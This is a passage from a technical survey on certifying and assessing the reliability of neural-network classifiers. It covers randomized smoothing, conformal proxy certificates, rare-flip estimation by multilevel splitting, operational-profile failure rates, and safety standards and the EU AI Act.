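| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

(The article also lists 19 percent at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. That cannot be right, because 100,000 votes at this noise level certify no more than 1.91.)

These 2019 results come from 500 test images, so chance alone could shift the certified figures by about 4 points either way. Even so, 37 percent at radius 1 is well above the 22.4 percent of the largest LipNeXt network from 2026. However, smoothing takes more computing time and has a small chance of error. LipNeXt takes one pass through the network and involves no random draws, while the smoothed ResNet took about 100,000 passes and 110 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time. Without a certificate, a prediction took 100 passes and 0.15 seconds.

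Zargarbashi and colleagues also smoothed a pretrained vision transformer with σ = 0.5, using a diffusion model to remove much of the noise from each copy before classifying it. The classifier needed no training on noisy images. With 10,000 votes, its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 51.6 percent at radius 0.5 and 48.2 percent at radius 0.75.

The radii are still too small to cover the light haze discussed earlier. That haze changes a mid-grey image of ImageNet size by about 19.4. Certifying a radius that large with 100,000 unanimous votes would require a σ of about 5, which is five times the range from black to white.

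Certifying each test image also does not guarantee stability on future images, because the share of test images certified only estimates the share that would be certified in use. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, note that little research addresses certified stability over a whole distribution of inputs. They bound the error rate on new data, under perturbations within a certified radius, for a classifier that averages over noise in both its weights and its inputs.

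### Estimating the chance of a rare flip

Smoothing uses random noise to protect against deliberately chosen changes to the input. When the noise itself is the concern, as with a noisy sensor, a developer wants to know the probability that it changes the network's answer. The simplest way to estimate this probability is to draw N random perturbations and compute the fraction that change the answer. If the true probability is q, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of q, is about 1/√(Nq).

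For the CIFAR-10 photograph at distance 0.5 from a flat boundary, with noise of 0.1 per number, q is about 3 in 10 million. Estimating it to within 10 percent takes about 350 million draws. With 100,000 draws, a tester would almost certainly see no flips and could conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that q is below 7 in 100,000. This is the same as the unanimous-vote bound and is about 240 times the true value.

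Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, break the rare event into a series of common ones. They track how close each perturbed input comes to a flip, measured by the largest rival score minus the original class's score. This number, s, is negative until the label flips. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, works as follows:

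1. Draw N random perturbations and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that a tenth of them exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, where labels flip.

The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each level. For the photograph, a tenth of the noisy copies move at least 0.13 towards the boundary, and a tenth of those move at least 0.23. A tenth also pass each of the next four levels, at 0.31, 0.37, 0.43 and 0.48. Of the copies that pass the last level, 29 percent reach the boundary at 0.5, so the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or about 3 in 10 million.

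If the draws at every level were perfect, 10,000 per level would give a standard error of about 7.5 percent, which plain sampling would need more than 600 million draws to match. The small random steps reduce this advantage. With 1,000 steps per copy, a setting that Webb and colleagues used, the example takes about 60 million passes through the network. The advantage grows quickly for rarer flips, because making q ten times smaller adds only one level, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many draws.

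One test compared splitting with plain sampling on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that formal verification had already settled. Violations existed for 172 of these properties. Splitting found a violation for all 172, while plain sampling missed eight with 10 billion draws per property. Both methods correctly reported no violations for the other 328. A plain sampling run took about three minutes, and a splitting run took about three seconds. On a much larger network for CIFAR-100, with about 2 million weights, splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate.

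An estimated probability can show changes in stability that a yes-or-no certificate does not. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network while training it to be stable under changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. As training went on, random changes of up to 0.2 per pixel altered the predicted class less often. Random changes of up to 0.3 began to alter it more often again after about 20 passes through the data.

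### Why the estimate is not a bound

Anyone can check a flip that splitting finds by running the network on that input, but the result is much less certain when splitting finds none. The algorithm would never stop when q is zero, so Webb and colleagues end it once the running estimate drops below a chosen threshold, and then report zero as an estimate of q.

The method is unbiased only if each level's draws represent all the perturbations above that level, and a limited number of small random steps does not ensure this. Suppose noise can change a photograph's label in two ways. It can carry the photograph over a smooth boundary, with probability 1 in a trillion, or into a tiny isolated region, with probability 1 in 10 million. The label changes abruptly at the edge of that region, and the scores nearby show no sign of it. Only about one run in 1,000 would hit the region among its first 10,000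 draws. In the other runs, the surviving draws gather near the smooth boundary, and their small steps may never reach the region. The estimate is then about 100,000 times too low. Repeating the run would give nearly the same wrong number, so close agreement between runs doesn't show that the estimate is right.

Webb and colleagues found that the method agreed closely with plain sampling wherever flips were common enough for plain sampling to work. This is good evidence for those cases, but the method is most useful where flips are too rare for this check. Cohen and colleagues chose not to use it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. Later estimators also use the network's internals, and Zhang and colleagues describe some of them as more efficient.

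A developer who needs a bound can get one from plain sampling, but this takes more computation. If about 6.9 million independent draws produce no flips, the developer can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that q is below one in a million. This bound applies only to the tested input and the stated noise.

### Calibrating a cheaper certificate

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed for smoothing by giving up the guarantee for each input. They replace most of the voting with a proxy, a quick rule that approves or rejects an answer, and limit how often it approves an answer that an attacker has flipped. The method takes the label from a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. The proxy then adds noise to one more copy and approves the label if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold λ.

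Choosing λ is a problem of conformal calibration, which uses a set of examples from the same source as future inputs. Leave attacks aside for the moment and suppose there are 500 calibration examples and a failure limit of 5 percent. If the next input and the 500 examples are exchangeable, the next input is equally likely to be any one of the 501. A threshold at which at most 5 percent of all 501 fail therefore fails on the next input with probability at most 5 percent. The next input is still unknown, so the rule counts it as a failure in advance:

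(1 + failures among the n calibration examples) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 500 and α = 0.05, this allows 24 failures. The developer picks the lowest threshold that meets the condition, because a lower threshold approves more answers.

To count failures, the developer runs the full smoothing certificate once on every calibration example. If smoothing certifies an example at radius r, no attack within r can flip its label, so approving it is safe. A failure is an example that the proxy approves but smoothing does not certify. This count overstates the danger, because some uncertified examples are stable anyway.

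An attack changes the input that the proxy sees, so the calibration limit has to be stricter. If the proxy approves noisy copies of a clean input with probability q, moving the input by r can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ), by the same flat-boundary argument. To keep false approvals below 5 percent under attack when r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the developer has to keep them below 2.7 percent on the calibration examples, which allows 12 failures out of 500 instead of 24.

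Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using this radius, noise level and 5 percent limit.

| Method | Inputs certified | Passes for the certificate | Passes including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, with smoothing when it rejects | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

Using the proxy alone reduces the computation for the certificate by a factor of 1,950, but for the full process by a factor of only 39, because the label still takes 50 passes. A variant takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy copy, so it needs only one pass, but it guarantees only that this randomised answer is rarely both approved and different from the clean one.

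The combined method certifies more inputs than smoothing does, but this may not be an improvement, because the extra 2.29 percent of inputs are those that the proxy approved and smoothing did not certify. The number of passes the combined method needs depends on how often the proxy rejects an answer. The 779 passes correspond to a rejection rate of 39.9 percent, but the proxy alone rejected 43.9 percent in the table, which would mean about 857 passes.

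At about the same radius, smoothing certified the correct answer for 56.1 percent of the images, the proxy approved it for 48.5 percent, and the largest LipNeXt, a Lipschitz-bounded network, certified it for 41.2 percent. The proxy's guarantee is the weakest of the three, since any single approval may be wrong.

The proxy becomes less useful as the radius grows. At radius 0.5, it certified 29 percent of the images, compared with 55 percent for smoothing, and the combined method still needed 1,512 passes. At radius 0.75, no threshold met the limit, so the proxy certified no images. Increasing the number of noisy copies of each calibration example to 20,000 raised the share of images certified by the vision transformer's proxy at radius 0.5 from 37.5 to 49.8 percent, and each later certificate still needed only one pass.

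The same approach works for text if the noise deletes random words or word fragments instead of changing pixels. For a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, smoothing certified 89.3 percent of articles against one edit, and the proxy accepted 70.7 percent against one insertion. For five edits and five insertions, the figures were 14.6 and 4.5 percent, respectively.

### When inputs change

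A smoothing certificate holds for any input, but the proxy's limit holds only if the clean inputs in use are exchangeable with the calibration examples. Suppose that, under attack, a proxy falsely approves 1 percent of daytime photographs and 20 percent of night-time ones. The overall rate is just under 2 percent if 5 percent of the photographs are taken at night, but it rises to 8.6 percent if that share reaches 40 percent in winter, even though neither the network nor the proxy has changed. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent unlabelled inputs, but this restores the limit only after someone notices the shift.

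The guarantee covers an attacker who alters each input, but not one who chooses which inputs arrive, for example by submitting only night-time photographs. The network's training images are unsuitable for calibration because the network has already fitted them and may be more stable on them than on new images.

Even with exchangeable data, the limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each. At radius 0, where the limit was 5 percent, the false-approval rate averaged 5.00 percent with a standard deviation of 0.93 points, so roughly half of the sets must have produced a rate above the limit. With 5,000 images per set, the standard deviation fell to 0.45 points. A developer who needs the limit to hold for their particular calibration set should aim for a lower rate.

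The full smoothing certificates are based on sampled votes, so up to 0.1 percent of them may be wrong. The calibration treats them all as valid, and allowing for these errors raises the 5 percent limit to about 5.1 percent.

### When failures gather in one group

Some classes have more false approvals than others. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at radius 0.12, where an approval is false if smoothing did not certify it.

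| Class | Images approved | False approvals, share of all images | False approvals, share of approved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.51% | 3.8% |
| Truck | 62.1% | 3.46% | 5.6% |
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.75% | 12.0% |
| Deer | 25.4% | 3.16% | 12.4% |
| All ten classes | 47.0% | 2.80% | 5.95% |

The proxy approved few images of cats and deer, but about one in eight of those approvals lacked a certificate. Someone who relies only on approved answers would face about three times as much risk with a deer as with a ship. Just above the threshold, 10 to 11 percent of inputs were falsely approved, compared with 0.1 percent among the tenth of inputs with the highest scores.

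Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method where occasional errors are tolerable, such as when auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. It is a poor fit for a medical system if the failures may all fall on one group of patients. They mention separate thresholds for each class as a remedy, but this requires much more data. At radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5 and a 5 percent limit, a threshold needs at least 244 calibration examples to approve anything, so separate thresholds for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need at least 244,000. The system would also have to choose the threshold by the predicted class, which a successful attack changes. If an attack caused a cat to be classified as a dog, for example, the system would apply the threshold for dogs.

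## Reliability as a failure rate in use

People who operate a classifier usually want to know how often it will fail for any reason, not only how often a corruption or an attack will change its answer. Engineers call this reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, defines it in the standard way as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. As a number, it is the probability of operating without failure for that time.

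When a system answers separate requests, engineers often count requests, or demands, instead of hours. If each demand fails independently with probability p, the reliability over n demands is (1 − p)^n. A classifier that mislabels 1 image in 1,000 therefore has a 90 percent chance of labeling 100 images without a mistake, and a 37 percent chance of labeling 1,000 without one.

### Reliability and its neighbours

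Reliability is easy to confuse with accuracy, robustness, safety and availability. A classifier that reads traffic lights for a car could have any one of these properties without being reliable.

| Property | Meaning | An unreliable version that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of a test set that it labels correctly | Right about 99.9% of test photographs, all taken in sunshine, in a car that drives mostly in fog |
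| Robustness | The answer survives changes to the input | Answers "green" to every image |
| Safety | Freedom from intolerable harm | Rejects every image, so the car stays parked |
| Availability | Share of time it is ready to answer | Answers day and night by tossing a coin |

A fifth version of the traffic-light classifier is reliable but has none of the other properties. It is used on a single route with large, clear lights, where it misreads 1 image in 100,000. It does badly on a test set of difficult photographs, and an attacker could easily fool it. Every mistake it makes on the route is to read a red light as green, and each one puts it out of service for a month.

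The version that rejects every image is an extreme case of a useful method. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, observe that a classifier that always rejects makes no mistakes but is useless, so designers have to balance rejections against mistakes.

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) defines reliability as working without failure under normal operation, and robustness as staying correct under specified faults or conditions. The boundary between them depends on the application. For example, fog is unusual for a car in the desert but part of normal operation at a northern harbour.

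### The operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. The failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of how common each one is multiplied by the error rate under it. Suppose a classifier has this profile:

| Condition | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 1% | 0.95 points |
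| Mildly corrupted | 4% | 5% | 0.20 points |
| Severely corrupted | 1% | 40% | 0.40 points |
| All inputs | 100% | | 1.55% |

Severe corruption affects one image in 100 but causes about a quarter of the failures. If severe corruption becomes five times as common and clean images fall to 91 percent of the total, the failure rate doubles to 3.11 percent, and severe corruption causes nearly two thirds of the failures. The chance of classifying 100 independent images without a mistake falls from 21 to 4 percent, although the classifier has not changed.

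The profile can also determine whether training for stability is worthwhile. Suppose a more stable classifier has error rates of 2, 4 and 20 percent under the three conditions. Under the original profile, it fails on 2.26 percent of inputs, compared with 1.55 percent for the less stable classifier. Under the harsher profile, it does slightly better than the less stable classifier, failing on 2.98 percent of inputs rather than 3.11 percent.

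The average error rate on a corruption benchmark reflects the benchmark's own mix of conditions, so it is not a failure rate in use. On a test set with equal numbers of clean, mildly corrupted and severely corrupted images, the original classifier would have an error rate of 15.3 percent, ten times its failure rate in use. A developer can still estimate the failure rate from such a test set by weighting each condition's error rate by how common that condition is in use.

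The number of known faults is an equally poor guide. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a class that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, apply this reasoning to adversarial perturbations. They argue that a search that ignores the profile may waste effort on inputs that rarely occur, and propose looking for those that are likely in use. This makes sense for accidental failures, but an attacker can repeatedly submit inputs that would otherwise be rare.

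### What tests without failures show

If N independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. This is the same binomial bound that applies to unanimous votes in randomized smoothing.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Duration at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days |
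| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure raises the first requirement from 30,000 tests to about 47,000. Each test of a classifier also needs a correct label, which often takes more work than running the test. Even a perfect score on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, and only for images like those in the test set.

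The tests also have to be independent draws from the operational profile. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in 17 minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If all the frames within a second succeed or fail together, they amount to only 1,000 tests and support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. All the frames also come from one drive, perhaps in one kind of weather.

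### Very low failure rates

Some safety-critical systems have to meet much stricter targets, such as less than one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that such requirements prompted their earlier work on the subject. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take about 340 years.

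*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods cannot, in practice, establish the low failure rates required of life-critical software. It also concludes that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that developers find and fix, still require excessive testing. Redundancy does not solve the problem either, because multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs assumes that they fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm this at such low rates.

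Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion after considering a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. Combining these sources lets an assessor justify a higher level of reliability, but not an ultrahigh one.

A Bayesian calculation shows how little a successful record implies about a much longer future. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the next m also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 successes, that probability is about 50 percent for the next 1,000 demands but only 0.1 percent for the next million.

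These arguments do not rule out more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For example, testing may be enough to demonstrate a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Adding prior evidence

An assessor who already has evidence that a system is good, such as its design records, may need fewer tests. But Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution over failure rates, and the evidence supports only a few statements about that distribution. Conservative Bayesian methods therefore use the worst prior that fits those statements, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes as the prior that gives the lowest confidence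 after testing.

Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a larger number b. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, and the rest just above b, where a long run of successes is least surprising. After n independent tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n ].

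Suppose the target failure rate b is 1 in 10,000, and the assessor starts with confidence θ that the true rate is no higher than ε, which is 1 in a million. If θ is 90 percent, about 7,500 tests give 95 percent confidence in the target, a quarter of the usual number. If θ is 50 percent, it takes about 29,700 tests, so the prior evidence reduces the testing very little. For a target of 1 in a billion, starting from 90 percent confidence in a rate 100 times lower, it takes about 750 million tests. A strong prior can therefore reduce the testing needed, but the assessor still has to justify that prior without having tested the system at those rates.

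*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be dependent and the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor can become less confident in a system as failure-free runs accumulate. For example, suppose two explanations are equally likely at first. Either each run fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000, or all runs succeed or fail together, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. The probability of 100,000 successes in a row is 0.005 percent under the first explanation and 99.9 percent under the second. After that record, the assessor should be nearly certain that the second explanation, with its higher failure probability, is correct.

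Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extends these methods from confidence in a bound to reliability itself, defined as the probability that software will operate without failure in future. He derives the lowest value of this probability over a collection of possible priors.

### Combining local robustness with the profile

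Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate a classifier's failure rate by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells. If O_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell, the failure rate is

λ = Σ O_i λ_i.

This is the same sum as for the three levels of corruption, with cells in place of levels. Their main example is a challenge from the company Siemens Mobility, in which the inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1 and have two possible labels, such as red and green lights. The method has four steps:

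1. Choose a cell size smaller than the separation between the classes, so that each cell should contain only one true label. In the example, the estimated separation parameter r is 0.004013, so they use cells 0.004 wide, which makes 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the profile from the data by centring a smooth bump on each data point and averaging the bumps. The height at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives O_i.
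3. Draw random points evenly from each cell and count the mistakes to estimate λ_i. The true label comes from the data points in the cell. If the cell is empty, the classifier's most common answer there serves as the true label. A cell whose data points have different labels counts as entirely wrong.
4. Add up the products, and combine the uncertainties of the estimates into an upper confidence bound on λ.

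Dividing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph into ten intervals would create 10^3072 cells, too many to test. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns short descriptions from which it can approximately rebuild the images. They estimate the profile for these descriptions, select the most probable cells and test random perturbations of images from them, using Webb and colleagues' splitting method for rare flips. Processing the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 one at a time, at 6.74 seconds each, takes about 43 hours.

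| Data | Ordinary test error | Average error over cells | Error weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens example, the profile raises the average because the data are densest near the boundary, where most mistakes occur. For MNIST, it lowers the average because the classifier does better in the more common cells.

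*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to two vehicles. One is a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment and has to recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and its docking cage. A hazard analysis shows how a misclassification could bring the robot too close to an object, and a fault tree connects the classifier's error rate to the probability of such an event. Adversarial training made this classifier more robust.

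The other vehicle is a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its mean average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the classifier less reliable. They summarise reliability as generalisability times robustness, where generalisability is performance on new inputs from the profile.

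### Whether the assumptions hold

The estimated failure rate of 0.49 percent for the Siemens example is hard to reconcile with its test error of 1.80 percent. Zhao and colleagues take the low average over cells as a sign that the network is robust. But they also assume that the data represent the operational profile, in which case the test error estimates the same failure rate.

The empty cells may explain part of the difference. Siedel and colleagues report 4,674 data points for what appears to be the same dataset, so at least 92 percent of the 62,500 cells are empty. In an empty cell, the method effectively checks the classifier against its own labels. If the classifier gives the wrong label throughout the cell, the method takes that label as true and records no mistakes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails in regions where the classifier does worse than guessing, and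 suggest asking people to label such regions.

The assumption that each cell has one true label also depends on the estimated separation, which can shrink as more data arrive. Dong and colleagues use a radius of 0.3 per pixel for MNIST. That radius is large enough to include some of Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, though random draws would seldom produce one.

The method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. For CIFAR-10, this amounts to testing the network on noisy images, which helps explain why the estimate of 23.4 percent is nearly three times the ordinary test error. If the cameras in use produce much less noise than this, the estimate is too high.

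The profile may be unknown or may change. Developers often collect equal numbers of training images from each class, regardless of how often each class will occur in use. Zhao and colleagues point out that estimating the profile doesn't require labels, so a developer can use recordings from similar products and update the estimate during operation.

Dong and colleagues may also count the profile twice in their version for images. They draw images at random from the dataset and then give more weight to those from denser regions. But if the dataset represents the profile, images from denser regions are already more common in it. Suppose 90 percent of images are daytime scenes with a 1 percent error rate, and 10 percent are night scenes with a 20 percent error rate. The failure rate is 2.9 percent. If the two groups fill equally large regions, so that day images are nine times as dense, the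 weighted average is only 1.2 percent.

Another weakness of the upper bound is that it treats the errors in the estimates for different cells as independent, even though each bump in the estimated profile spreads over thousands of neighbouring cells. With 62,500 equally important cells, the relative error of the total would be 250 times smaller than that of a single cell if the errors were independent, but no smaller if they were perfectly correlated. Zhao and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify.

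The published bound for the Siemens example is 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. But the formula and the printed variance of 0.000004 give a bound of about 0.88 percent. The published figure matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. Neither bound accounts for wrong labels in empty cells. Siedel and colleagues say that the method doesn't scale well to high dimensions and that it is unclear exactly what its result represents.

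A verifier could replace the random draws in a cell, but it would be useful only if it proved stability over most of the cell. In 3,072 dimensions, a proven region half as wide as its cell fills about 10^−925 of the cell's volume, so a cautious assessor would have to count almost the whole cell as wrong.

A certificate is more useful if the corruption has a known limit. The failure rate is then at most the share of inputs without a correct certified answer, plus the probability that corruption exceeds the certified radius. For the CIFAR-10 network with 66.0 percent certified accuracy at 2/255 per value, this bound is at least 34 percent. Ordinary tests can support much lower rates, but only for the mix of corruptions they contain. The certified bound still holds if the corruption changes within its limit, as long as the clean inputs stay representative.

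### Profiles with stated uncertainty

Recent methods rely less on a single estimated profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) assesses systems made of several language models. It divides their tasks into groups of similar difficulty, estimates a failure probability for each group, and uses a range of possible profiles. The range comes from the imprecise Dirichlet model, which adds a fixed number of imaginary observations to a usage log and lets them fall in any group.

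The same approach works for the three levels of corruption. Suppose a log of 100 inputs contains 95 clean, 4 mildly corrupted and 1 severely corrupted, and the assessor adds two imaginary observations. If both are clean, the estimated failure rate is 1.54 percent, and if both are severely corrupted, it is 2.30 percent. With 10,000 logged inputs in the same proportions, the range narrows to 1.55–1.56 percent. The range reflects only the uncertainty due to the log's limited size, not uncertainty about the error rates or a later change in the weather.

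*CUBICS* (2026) estimates success rates separately for situations defined by rain, wind and time of day, and combines them into a marginal guarantee. Its simulated test has 5,000 operating cycles, so a situation that occurs 1 percent of the time would appear in about 50 of them. If 20 of those cycles failed, the 95 percent confidence interval for that situation's failure rate would run from about 26 to 55 percent. Rare conditions are therefore the hardest to assess, even when they cause many of the failures.

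Other successors concern language models. Zhao reports an example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. If 90 percent of a user's tasks were like the first test and 10 percent like the second, the model would succeed about 87 percent of the time. With the opposite mix, it would succeed about 59 percent of the time.

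Zhao also keeps the idea of local robustness, but replaces the uniform distribution within a cell with the variations that users actually produce, such as different wordings of the same request. He cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That result isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't show how often users choose each format. Zhao presents the combined assessment as a research programme that still needs validation.

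## Engineering standards and system design for classifiers

Engineers had criteria for reliable systems long before neural networks. Safety-related software needs a specification to test against, and engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. The system around the software should tolerate faults, fail no more often than a stated rate and degrade gracefully, which means losing some functions without failing completely. Someone must also monitor the system in use. A neural classifier meets few of these criteria directly, so developers need substitutes.

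### A specification to test against

The specification of an ordinary program gives the right output for every allowed input. Nobody can specify in terms of pixels when an image shows a pedestrian, so developers train a classifier instead. They can still specify which inputs the classifier has to handle and how stable its outputs must be.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the robustness of neural networks in its 24029 series. Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview of methods. Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is about mathematical proofs. It requires developers to describe the set of possible inputs, called the domain, by clearly defined attributes. For example, a face detector's domain might be limited to faces that measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and are more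 than 70 percent visible. A stability criterion must state the domain, the possible outputs and the expected property, and must hold throughout the domain, not just for a set of examples.

Most proofs establish only local properties. ISO's example is that one image of a car keeps its label under rotations of up to 5 degrees, and ISO warns that such a guarantee doesn't extend to other images. A realistic criterion also has to exclude inputs near a decision boundary, where no classifier is stable, or allow the classifier to return no label there.

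Part 3, which covers statistical tests, was still a draft in December 2025 (ISO, 2025). BSI, the British standards body, issued that draft for comment in February 2026 (BSI, 2026). Under the draft, developers choose a measure, such as the drop in accuracy under a perturbation, the share of tests that fail or the probability of a failure. The draft specifies no thresholds. Developers must set one before the assessment and justify it.

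A threshold on the drop in accuracy can favour the worse classifier. If the allowed drop is 5 points, a classifier that falls from 95 to 88 percent in fog fails, while one that falls from 70 to 68 percent passes. Developers who set no threshold at the start may choose one after measuring a baseline, which lets them pick a value their network already meets. Because the rule compares the measured failure rate with the threshold, a classifier can pass a small test by luck. If the threshold is 1 percent and the true failure rate is 2 percent, 100 independent tests have a 13 percent chance of producing no failures.

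Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a similar procedure from the French research programme Confiance.ai. Each requirement sets the largest tolerable change in the classifier's behaviour at a given strength of perturbation. If the classifier narrowly misses the requirement, the tester can weaken the perturbation until the classifier passes. The tester then knows what strength the classifier can withstand, but the original requirement remains unmet. Industrial partners tried the procedure on weld inspection and demand forecasting, but the results are confidential.

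### Tracing behaviour to requirements

In ordinary software, an engineer can point to the line that implements a rule, such as "accept the mango if its softness is above 0.5", but no single weight in a neural network implements a requirement. Retraining to fix one mistake can change every weight, so developers have to repeat all their tests, including those for behaviour they didn't mean to change.

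ISO's draft requires developers to document how they selected, generated or altered each test dataset, and which aspect of robustness it represents. A reviewer can then trace a requirement about fog to the foggy images and the test result, but not to the part of the network responsible.

Another substitute is to check which parts of an input influenced the answer. ISO's 2023 standard suggests testing whether the most influential pixels in a picture of a vehicle lie on a particular part, such as the wheels. It notes that two networks can give very different results that are both acceptable, and proposes that experts vote to settle disputes. The later draft adds that each result is valid only for a single input and may be hard to generalise.

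### Failure rates in safety standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets numerical failure targets at four safety integrity levels. For a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the strictest level requires an average failure probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per demand. For a function in continuous operation, it requires a dangerous failure rate between one per billion hours and one per 100 million hours.

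Engineers usually calculate these rates for random hardware faults, such as a worn relay. The standard addresses software mistakes mainly by prescribing development methods. A misclassification resembles a software mistake because the same weights normally give the same wrong answer to the same image. Developers therefore can't calculate its rate from component wear and have to estimate it by testing on the operational profile.

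ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road-vehicle hazards that occur without a malfunction, such as a camera system misreading a scene in heavy rain. It therefore suits classifiers better than standards that cover only malfunctions. Developers identify the conditions that trigger such errors, set their own acceptance criteria and collect evidence that the vehicle meets them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and also leaves the acceptable error rate to each system's safety case.

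The 2024 edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning calls for an analysis of the stability of both the learning algorithm (algorithmic stability) and the trained model (input stability). Like the road-vehicle standards, it sets no universal perturbation size that a classifier must withstand, or share of inputs on which it must do so.

### The EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics they used, but the article sets no minimum.

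Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats accidental and deliberate perturbations separately. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which may involve redundancy, backups or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers also need measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article does not require a robustness certificate, and a provider could not derive a certified radius from its wording.

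The law leaves the details to harmonised standards. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission has requested standards on accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. The draft on these subjects is prEN 18229-2, whose comment period in Serbia closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). A Luxembourg government list from Portail Qualité shows the 2026 quality management standard, EN 18286, as published and prEN 18229-1, the companion part on trustworthiness, as still under development.

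To speed up this work, the European standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry is favourable. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say that comments from the enquiry will then be held over until the next version. The first edition may therefore still contain a robustness test that reviewers found too weak.

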